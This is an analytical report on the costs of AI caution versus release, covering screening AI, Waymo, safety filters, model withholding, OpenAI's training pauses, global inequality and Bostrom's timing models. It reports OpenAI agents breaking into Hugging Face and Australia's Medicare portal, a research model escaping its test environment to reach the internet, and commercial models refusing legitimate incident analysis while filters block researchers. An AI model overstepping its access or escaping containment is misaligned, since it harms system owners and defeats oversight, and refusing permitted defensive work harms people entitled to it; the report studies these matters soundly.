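According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence on tasks such as spotting abnormalities in images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram,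 as is standard. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods wrongly flagged 1.5% of women without cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44% less reading to do. At those rates, if a country that screens a million women a year waited another year to adopt the software, its radiologists would miss about 1,400 cancers that they could have found with it.

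How much those women would have lost is less certain. Some slow-growing cancers do little harm if doctors find them later. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Most of any benefit goes to patients and health services rather than to the company that sells the software.

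The software that reads mammograms is a specialised image reader, so a hold on the most capable general-purpose models would not have delayed this benefit. Anthropic made a similar point when it replied to Altman that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models. People who cite mammograms against such rules need to show that frontier models bring comparable benefits, or that the rules would spread to ordinary software.

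Driverless taxis are a harder case. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). On November 11, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo says nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided.

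If Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on freeways too, they would have 18 for every 100 that human drivers would have had, and banning them would cause up to 82 more. Passengers and other motorists would suffer most of those injuries, while Waymo would lose fares. But the 82% is an average from the company's own analysis. Cars that are very safe on ordinary streets could still be unusually dangerous to a road crew, so we can't tell from the published average whether California raised a false alarm.

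The ban leaves most of the benefit in place, since Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order does not apply there. Waymo presumably feared that an accident would cost it more than the lost fares.

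### Filters that stop the wrong people

Developers also raise false alarms about individual requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Such filters are hard to get right in biology, where a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells can look much like a terrorist's.

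Suppose a model gets a million biology requests a day, ten of them from people planning harm. A filter that blocks nine of those ten and only 1% of the rest would still block about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If each of these wastes $20 of a researcher's time, the filter costs $73 million a year. That is cheap if it even slightly reduces the chance of a pandemic. It would be much harder to justify if the blocked researchers were working on a vaccine, or if terrorists could get the same answers elsewhere. Either way, researchers bear nearly all the cost, and the developer may hardly notice it.

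In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, leaving its staff with more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. OpenAI had been testing its agents with reduced safeguards, so the attackers had fewer restrictions than the staff investigating the attack.

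Nobody has measured how often this happens or how long the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep their own vetted model for work that commercial models reject. It did not ask providers to drop their safeguards.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Developers often justify withholding a dangerous model by saying it gives defenders time to prepare. Commey's paper models when this works. State agencies and organised criminals can steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries, or use a similar foreign model. A small hospital often can't do any of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders more.

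In his main example, skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. Everyone in a group who is still searching has the same chance of success in any given month. After a year, 61 of every 100 attackers would have a substitute, but only 50 of every 100 defenders. If the developer had published the weights at the start, the other 39 attackers and 50 defenders would have had the model too.

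Publishing the weights would also help low-skilled criminals, who would almost never have found a substitute. Releasing the model can therefore do more harm than good even when skilled attackers are faster than defenders. Commey compares four policies, taking into account this harm, the everyday benefits of access, the work that defenders do with the model, and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. He recorded which policy was best under each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

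| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish the weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Keep access under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

In this model, the safeguards on published weights are worth having even though experts can remove them, because they deter some casual criminals. Permanent control is best in 38.2% of combinations when low-skilled misuse is in the top quarter of its range, and in 2.5% when it is in the bottom quarter.

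These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3%, and when he narrowed them, it fell to 7.7%. He also had no measurements of how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes. The closest evidence he cites is a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That suggests roughly when a free substitute appears, but an attacker with stolen weights doesn't have to wait for one, and a hospital may take much longer to start using one.

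Commey's most awkward point for premise 3 is that a developer can profit from restriction. Controlled access protects its subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent on it and gives it data about how they use the model, whether or not anyone is safer. In a hypothetical case, 50 large companies would each pay $20 million, or $1 billion in total, for a model that their competitors can't get. Releasing it to everyone would bring in only $900 million but would give hospitals and small businesses $5 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. If the developer restricted the model because of a false alarm, it would make $100 million more than by releasing it, while hospitals and small businesses would lose that $5 billion benefit.

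Such a developer would be too cautious about public release, for selfish reasons. Commey notes that the opposite also happens when a company publishes weights to undercut a rival's product or to make its own model an industry standard, and other people are harmed by the misuse. A developer's interests may favor releasing a model or withholding it, depending on what the developer sells.

### Who had to wait for Claude Mythos

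Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. This resembled the policy of serving defenders first, except that Anthropic did not publish the weights afterwards. Everyone else waited about two months for most of that ability, until Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became available to the public on June 9.

Those two months helped only if the chosen organisations repaired their systems before attackers obtained something similar and before the public release. If repairs take 1/μ years on average, attackers need 1/λ years to find a substitute, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

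μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

His main example assumes that defenders need nearly five months to deploy their protection, in which case a two-month head start succeeds only about 32% of the time. If they need one month, the same head start succeeds about 82% of the time. So how long Anthropic waited mattered less than how fast the recipients could work.

Anyone Anthropic did not select had to wait, possibly including a regional hospital, a small bank, or a volunteer who maintains free software. Some of them still gained, because when a selected company repairs a program that everybody uses, the hospital is safer as soon as it installs the update. But nobody in the project is likely to check software that only the hospital runs. Criminals can also study a published repair to learn what flaw it fixes, so organisations that are slow to update may be in more danger than before.

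Two pieces of evidence suggest the restriction was not a serious false alarm. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them, so the people left waiting may have missed less than the publicity implied. By Anterola and colleagues' very uncertain figures, two months of unfiltered public access to such a model would also have added about $11 billion of expected harm from cybercrime. Outsiders were worse off under the restriction only if they would have gained more than that from access.

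It is harder to say whether Anthropic lost money by waiting. The company gave up two months of wider sales, but the restriction also advertised the model's power and may have won over large customers.

### When the developer pays for caution

OpenAI's pauses are clearer cases of a developer losing out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since removed live internet access from frontier training and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

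OpenAI spent at least $17 billion on research in 2025. At that rate, eleven days of research cost about $500 million, but the eleven-day pause in September covered only part of the company's work, and some of the staff could do other things. The pause also gave rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Customers could still use the models OpenAI had already released.

Outsiders may still lose if better models arrive later. American users' annual gain from AI grew by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. If the pause put the whole industry eleven days behind that trend for a year, American users would lose about $2.5 billion. The real loss is probably far smaller, because only one company paused and much of the growth came from new users rather than better models. Premise 3 could well be true for a short halt by one company among several.

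The September pause was also not clearly a false alarm, since a model had escaped its test environment. The developer paid for the pause, but much of the benefit of better containment will go to people outside the company. This reverses the usual complaint that developers benefit while outsiders bear the harm, and it suggests that developers left to themselves may pause too little.

### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

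Critics of rapid release also reply to Altman and the economists of the drug lag that most false alarms only postpone a benefit, whereas some misses do permanent harm. For example, a model might bring $10 billion a year indefinitely if it is safe and do $2 trillion of harm if it is dangerous. At a discount rate of 5%, the benefit is worth $200 billion today. If the choice were between releasing the model now and never releasing it, society should accept up to a 9% chance of danger. But if a year of testing would settle whether the model is safe, waiting costs only about $10 billion, so society should release it untested only if the chance of danger is below 0.5%.

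Real tests are less conclusive than that, and a delay harms some people more than others. A patient who needs a treatment this year may die if it is delayed by a year, even if the delay loses society only a twentieth of the treatment's value. The argument about lives lost while waiting for superintelligence starts from such patients. People in poor countries may have the fewest alternatives while they wait.

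A delay can also become permanent. Some of the drugs missing from Peltzman's figures were never developed because the cost of approval made them not worth pursuing. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the FDA stopped that trial and similar ones elsewhere, including some for liver and colorectal cancer. The Hoover essay estimates that this set the field back by perhaps a decade. An AI developer that can't release a model may likewise lose its investors and abandon the project, but several companies are building similar models, so another would probably finish the work.

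Most missed dangers can also be corrected. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, and Waymo can take its cars off the freeway. The argument for waiting is strongest when a release could kill many people or when the developer plans to publish the weights. It is much weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers and whose worst likely effect is more fraud. The developer can withdraw that model within hours, and a year's delay could harm outsiders more than the fraud would.

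## Rich and poor countries

About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, and nearly all of them are outsiders. Critics of fast release say these people are especially exposed to dangers that developers miss, while defenders say the same people lose the most when a useful model arrives late. To compare countries, we need to know what each gains from a release, what it would lose from a missed danger or a false alarm, and how much say it has in the decision.

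### Who uses AI

Microsoft uses anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, to estimate the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The table compares its estimates for the Global North and the Global South, loose terms for richer and poorer countries. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the first-quarter 2026 figures from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

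| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed because use in the South has grown almost as fast proportionally. The worldwide rate of use in the second quarter was 18.8%, which implies that about four-fifths of working-age people, and about two-thirds of AI users, live in the South. The South accounts for roughly two-thirds of the growth in users since early 2025.

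These figures count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses it all day. Other measures show much larger gaps. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The upper-middle-income figure is low partly because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. A smaller share of people in poor countries use the internet, so the gap across whole populations is even larger.

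Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with the amount expected from its working-age population. Singapore used 4.6 times as much as expected, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so the average working-age Singaporean used about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Anthropic also found that 1% higher income per head was associated with about 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich uses about five times as much. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income may therefore distinguish the richest countries from the poorest but explain little of the variation in AI use among middle-income countries.

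Anthropic's researchers also saw no evidence that countries with low use were catching up or that countries with high use were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. India was among the top five countries by total Claude use, despite its low use per person.

### Where the profits go

The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI-related companies. Eleven are American, and only two, Alibaba and Tencent, come from a developing country, China. Five American companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina produces in a year. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's facilities are ready for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness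 is not*.

Heavy use of AI and large profits from it often occur in different countries. The United States, home to most of the companies, ranked 21st in use in the second quarter of 2026, at 33%, while Singapore reached 64.3%. A country with no AI industry benefits from a release almost entirely through consumer surplus and cheaper or better services, which can still be valuable. A student in Lagos gains from using a free chatbot even though Nigeria earns nothing.

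Developing countries earn some money from supplying the AI industry. They account for about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia. But work at the bottom of the supply chain pays little. Kenyans who labelled data to train frontier models earned as little as $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the country's minimum wage was about $1.20.

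In the World Bank's most optimistic growth scenario, AI would raise potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. If advanced economies produce $60 trillion a year and developing economies $40 trillion, one year of the extra growth would be worth about $1.4 trillion to the first group and $320 billion to the second, or roughly $1,000 and $47 per person. Developing countries, with about 82% of the people, would get about 18% of the gain. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to the wider use of AI in advanced economies, so the split could become more equal if developing economies used AI more widely.

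Some workers in poor countries may lose outright. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, mostly in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect on it. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, and could make workers more productive in another 16.2% and 18.7%, respectively. Poor countries are less exposed to job losses than rich ones, mainly because fewer of their people work in offices.

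### Pandemics

COVID-19 gives only partial support to the idea that the poorest countries, which have the fewest doctors and hospital beds, would suffer most if a released model helped terrorists make a virus. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths, or deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries, including India, had about 43% of the world's people and 53% of those deaths. High-income countries had 16% of the people and 15% of the deaths, while low-income countries had about 9% and 4%.

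Age probably explains much of this. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old than to the young, and half the people in low-income countries are under about 20. A young country can therefore have fewer deaths per head than an older one, even if weak health systems make an infection more dangerous at any given age. The figure for low-income countries is the least certain, because many of them do not register most deaths, so researchers had to rely on statistical models.

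Rich and poor countries differed much more in access to COVID-19 vaccines than in deaths. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) cites the pandemic as a case in which the world provided too little of what everyone needed, including fair distribution of vaccines.

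We cannot predict from COVID-19 how many people an engineered virus would kill, or which people. Low-income countries were protected by their young populations, but a virus that killed children and young adults would remove that protection, and many more of their people would die during a year's wait for vaccines. If the virus killed the same proportion of every population, low-income countries would suffer 9% of the deaths instead of 4%, and worse medical care would push their share higher. A very fast pandemic might instead hit the best-connected cities first and give remote places time to close their borders. Rich countries' laboratories might also fail to produce a vaccine, and unequal access would then matter less.

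Which countries suffer most also depends on how we measure harm. If a pandemic does $10 trillion of economic damage, rich countries will probably bear most of the loss, because they produce most of the world's output. Poor countries could still suffer more than half of the deaths.

### Cyberattacks

Many developing countries run old computer systems and have too few people who can detect an attack. But they also rely less on computers, so attacks can disrupt less. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. A clinic that keeps its records on paper can go on treating patients through an attack that would lock the computers of a European hospital.

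This protection weakens as countries go digital. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix are national networks that let millions of people pay each other instantly and cheaply across different banks and payment apps. A successful attack on either could stop much of the country's trade for days. The most exposed countries may therefore be middle-income ones, which have moved their payments and public records online faster than they have built defences. Even a country with few computers would suffer if an attack shut down the ports, banks or fuel suppliers it trades with.

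Poor countries may also not find out who attacked them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not notify the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. An independent laboratory, Transluce, noticed that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator. If two of the world's richest governments needed outsiders to tell them, a government with a handful of security staff could easily never learn of a similar intrusion. Lists of known incidents will then understate the harm to poor countries.

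Disinformation is a slower kind of harm. In 2025 Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million. Each African organisation had to serve about four times as many people as each European one.

### Extinction

If a released system kills everyone and every life counts equally, each country's share of the harm equals its share of the world's population. Developing countries would therefore bear about 82% of the harm. If they receive only 18% of the benefit, as in the World Bank's optimistic scenario, they should be much more cautious than rich countries.

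However, those benefits are measured in dollars, and a dollar's worth of medicine can save far more lives in a poor country than in a rich one. Suppose that 95% of the lives a safe model would save are in developing countries. The table applies the release formula to both cases, assuming that each group of countries counts only its own people. It sets the harm from a miss at 100 times the benefit of a safe release, so the threshold for the world as a whole is about 1%.

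| How we count the benefit | Developing countries' benefit share | Their release threshold | Rich countries' release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 18% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| In lives saved | 95% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

When gains and losses are counted in dollars, rich countries would release a model at odds of danger about 20 times as high as poor countries would accept, but when they are counted in lives, poor countries would accept higher odds than rich ones. The 95% is an assumption, and nobody knows how many lives frontier models will save or where. Still, the table shows how a critic and a defender can both argue on behalf of the world's poor and reach opposite conclusions. Some philosophers would add that a gain matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off, which would give poor countries' interests more weight on both sides of the decision.

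Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, wants developing countries to leave worries about human extinction to the rich world. In his foreword to the *World Development Report*, he argues that the more immediate question for them is whether they will again be late to a technological revolution. This is sensible advice for a health minister in Malawi, who can buy a diagnostic tool but has no influence over AI companies in San Francisco. It is less convincing as a view about releasing AI, because Malawians are as exposed to extinction as Californians, whether or not their government thinks about it.

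### What a year's delay costs

The loss from a delay depends on what people would use instead. Suppose an AI tool can detect 80% of tuberculosis cases. In a city where doctors already detect 75%, a year without the tool leaves five more cases in every hundred untreated. In a district without doctors, it leaves 80. Developing countries have the most to lose from delay because they often have no existing service for AI to replace, and the shortages are severe. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text.

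A 2025 trial in Sierra Leone provides some of the best evidence on what AI can add. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. The teacher planned each lesson, introduced it, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers of the other classes received the same training but taught as usual. An independent organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

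The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. By a benchmark for low- and middle-income countries, that equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. Google has an interest in the result, although it registered its plan in advance and left the testing to others. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where Google filed the plan, 1,637 students took the final test, 1,423 took both the first and final tests, and dropping out was not related to which classes had Gemini.

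Stronger students benefited most. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a student's starting level. If that holds across the whole range, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06, and those who started much lower gained nothing. Teachers reported that some students struggled to read or to use the devices. The researchers expect that helping weaker students will require changes in teaching as well as more capable models.

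Fewer than two-thirds of students in Sierra Leone finish junior secondary school. If the country could give every junior secondary student this tutor now but waited a year, some of this year's students would leave school before it arrived and never benefit from it.

The trial measured the value of using Gemini in organised lessons, which is different from the value of releasing one more model. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks of a staggered nine-week schedule and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. If Google had held back the newer model because of a false alarm, the lessons would have continued with the older one, and the loss would have been the difference between the two, which the trial did not measure. Likewise, if a false alarm held back a frontier model in 2026, Sierra Leone would still have its current AI tutor.

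### Small models and open weights

Many of the benefits the World Bank reports come from what it calls small AI, which does a narrow task or runs on cheap equipment. Rori, a text-message tutor in Ghana, produced nearly a year of extra learning in mathematics for about $5 a student. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560. An Indian tool that screens for tuberculosis by analyzing coughs correctly flagged nine in ten people. In Bangladesh, AI screening for a complication of diabetes raised the number of patients examined per day by nearly 40%.

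Holding back the next frontier model would have affected few of these uses of AI. The Telangana forecasts and the cough test use a different kind of AI from the kind that makes people worry about pandemics. This weakens the claim that poor countries lose most from caution about frontier models, just as mammography software weakens the claim about cancer patients.

Restrictions on published weights could do more damage. Developers in poor countries often adapt an open model to local languages, laws and equipment, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION are models for regional languages. An AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended too many laboratory tests in Nigeria, and an eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training data.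 Adapting a model can fix such problems, and developers can adapt it much more freely when they have its weights.

Developing countries may most need developers to publish their models' weights, but nobody can reverse that kind of release. A developer could publish the weights of an older model, or of one too weak to help make a virus, and keep its most dangerous model on its own computers. Local developers would get much of the benefit with little of the catastrophic risk. But they would still depend on foreign companies for the best models. A restricted release, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, would leave an American company to choose which countries' hospitals and banks get access early.

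### Electricity first

Schools cannot use AI tutors if they cannot power a computer. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity in 2024, and 68% lacked a consistent internet connection. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. The report also found that countries whose main languages have little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

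A village school that won't have electricity until 2031 loses nothing if a developer holds a model back from 2026 to 2027. If the delay proves unnecessary, it hurts people who are already connected, who may be poor by American standards but are generally better off than their neighbours. For many others, how soon they get AI depends much more on power lines, teachers and honest procurement than on when a developer releases a model.

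Gill wants poor countries to act quickly despite these shortages. He argues that small AI models can run offline on almost any hardware, and he warns of what happened to countries that missed the Industrial Revolution. When it began, Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times as rich. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the *World Development Report*, adds in the World Bank's press release that countries that build the foundations now, including power and skills, will be able to adopt and adapt AI. These are strong arguments for investing in electricity and schools, but they have less bearing on how cautious developers should be, because a year's pause before a release is short compared with the decades over which India fell behind.

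AI is also spreading faster than steam or electricity did. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and electricity took 40, but middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. People can use Rori on a basic phone because it needs only text messages. If AI can reach people before good infrastructure does, a delayed release will hurt more of them.

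Slow diffusion also weakens part of the critics' claim. Where few firms use AI, it displaces fewer jobs and there are fewer automated systems to fail. A biased model does no harm in a welfare office that cannot run it. The less a country uses AI, the less it gains from a release, but its exposure to a pandemic or to extinction stays about the same because these dangers also reach people who don't use AI. For the worst dangers, slow diffusion therefore weakens the case against delay more than it weakens the critics' case.

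### Safety that nobody can be shut out of

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be kept from benefiting. Disease eradication is an example, and Blomquist and colleagues ask whether AI safety is another. If a developer's tests stop a model from helping to cause a pandemic, they protect people in Laos who paid nothing for the tests.

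With public goods, everyone usually hopes somebody else will pay. Suppose extra tests would cost $40 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected harm, of which $25 billion would fall on the United States. The tests would be worth their cost to the world as a whole, but an American government that counted only harm to its own citizens would not pay for them. If the tests cost $10 billion, it would pay for them by itself, and everyone else would be protected for free. Poor countries therefore depend for their safety on American and Chinese self-interest, which will protect them from some dangers but not others.

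Some kinds of protection are only as good as the weakest country's contribution. A new disease can begin anywhere and cross borders before anyone notices, so rich countries would also gain from paying for monitoring in poor ones. Other kinds need only one success. If a laboratory found a reliable way to verify that a model is safe, every country could use it.

Developing countries have reasons to distrust talk of shared responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI with climate negotiations, in which poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would keep them from industrialising. The United Nations climate convention addressed this fear through the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but have different duties. For AI, this might mean strict tests for companies that train frontier models and light rules for an entrepreneur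 in Nairobi who adapts one. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that governments of poor countries cannot simply accept a promise of future abundance, because their countries could miss both the early benefits and any influence over the rules.

### Who has a say

Few developing countries have much influence over AI releases. Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, describes a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, at which technology executives signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety. The commitment recommends internal controls and outside audits, but the auditors report to committees of the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting since July to create their own standards body. No government from the Global South took part in either effort.

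Görgen mainly objects that the companies whose agents had escaped their control now write the rules for controlling them. A government could share that objection and still want models to arrive sooner. Gill and Görgen therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Gill is writing about how poor countries should use AI and Görgen about who should govern the companies that make it.

Many developing countries have also not yet worked out what they would ask for. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had. A government benefits less from a seat at a negotiation if it has no staff who can read a safety evaluation. Yet some countries have more bargaining power than their profits from AI suggest. India, for example, has so many users that developers who want their business have a reason to listen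 to its regulators.

### Inequality inside countries

South Africa's rate of AI use was 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the highest of any African country in Microsoft's ranking. But Davison (2026) argues in *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* that such figures are incomplete. A software developer in Cape Town may gain more from a new model than a retired farm worker in Kansas who never uses one, even though average AI use is higher in the United States.

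The benefits often go to people who were already doing well. A WhatsApp assistant that advised small businesses in Kenya helped only those already performing well, and in China the largest gains went to firms that were already highly productive. In Sierra Leone, stronger mathematics students also benefited more. If a developer holds back a safe model, the first people in poor countries to lose out will therefore tend to be city dwellers with smartphones and some education. If it releases a model that leads to a pandemic, those people will also have the best chance of reaching a hospital. Someone in a village without a clinic may have gained nothing from the release and have no doctor to treat them.

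## People alive now: the risk of catastrophe against the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a powerful enough AI could prevent most of those deaths, people in every country would die because of a delay, and the old would lose much more than the young. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much danger people alive today should accept to get such an AI sooner. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, so launching it would be a much bigger step than releasing any model available in 2026.

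Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about AI, argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future lives. In his 2026 paper, he takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and he counts only people who already exist.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation might kill her, but without it the disease soon will. He thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because we will all die of something within a few decades.

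His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

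(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the release formula with years of life in place of dollars. Success adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so B/H is 34 and the highest acceptable risk is 34/35, or about 97%. The earlier example gave a threshold of 1% because it assumed that the harm was 100 times the benefit. Bostrom's threshold is much higher because he assumes a very large benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

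### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, since safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of failure starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away, and the two balance when the risk has fallen to

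(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The best wait is therefore

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), the launch should come when the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the launch should wait until the risk is 3.4%, but even from 50% this takes only 3.9 years. If the risk falls by just 1% a year, the launch should go ahead at once at any risk below 69%. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work reduces it slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

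The assumed death rate makes these waits too short. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's figure gives the right average for years of life remaining, but it spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate near 0.8% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6% or 7%. An initial risk of 20% would then justify waiting about a decade instead of eight months.

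### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The table shows his waits, which assume safety progress of 10% a year. The second column, derived from his formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now would be better than never launching.

| Model | Highest risk, now or never | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Best wait from 80% risk |
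|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

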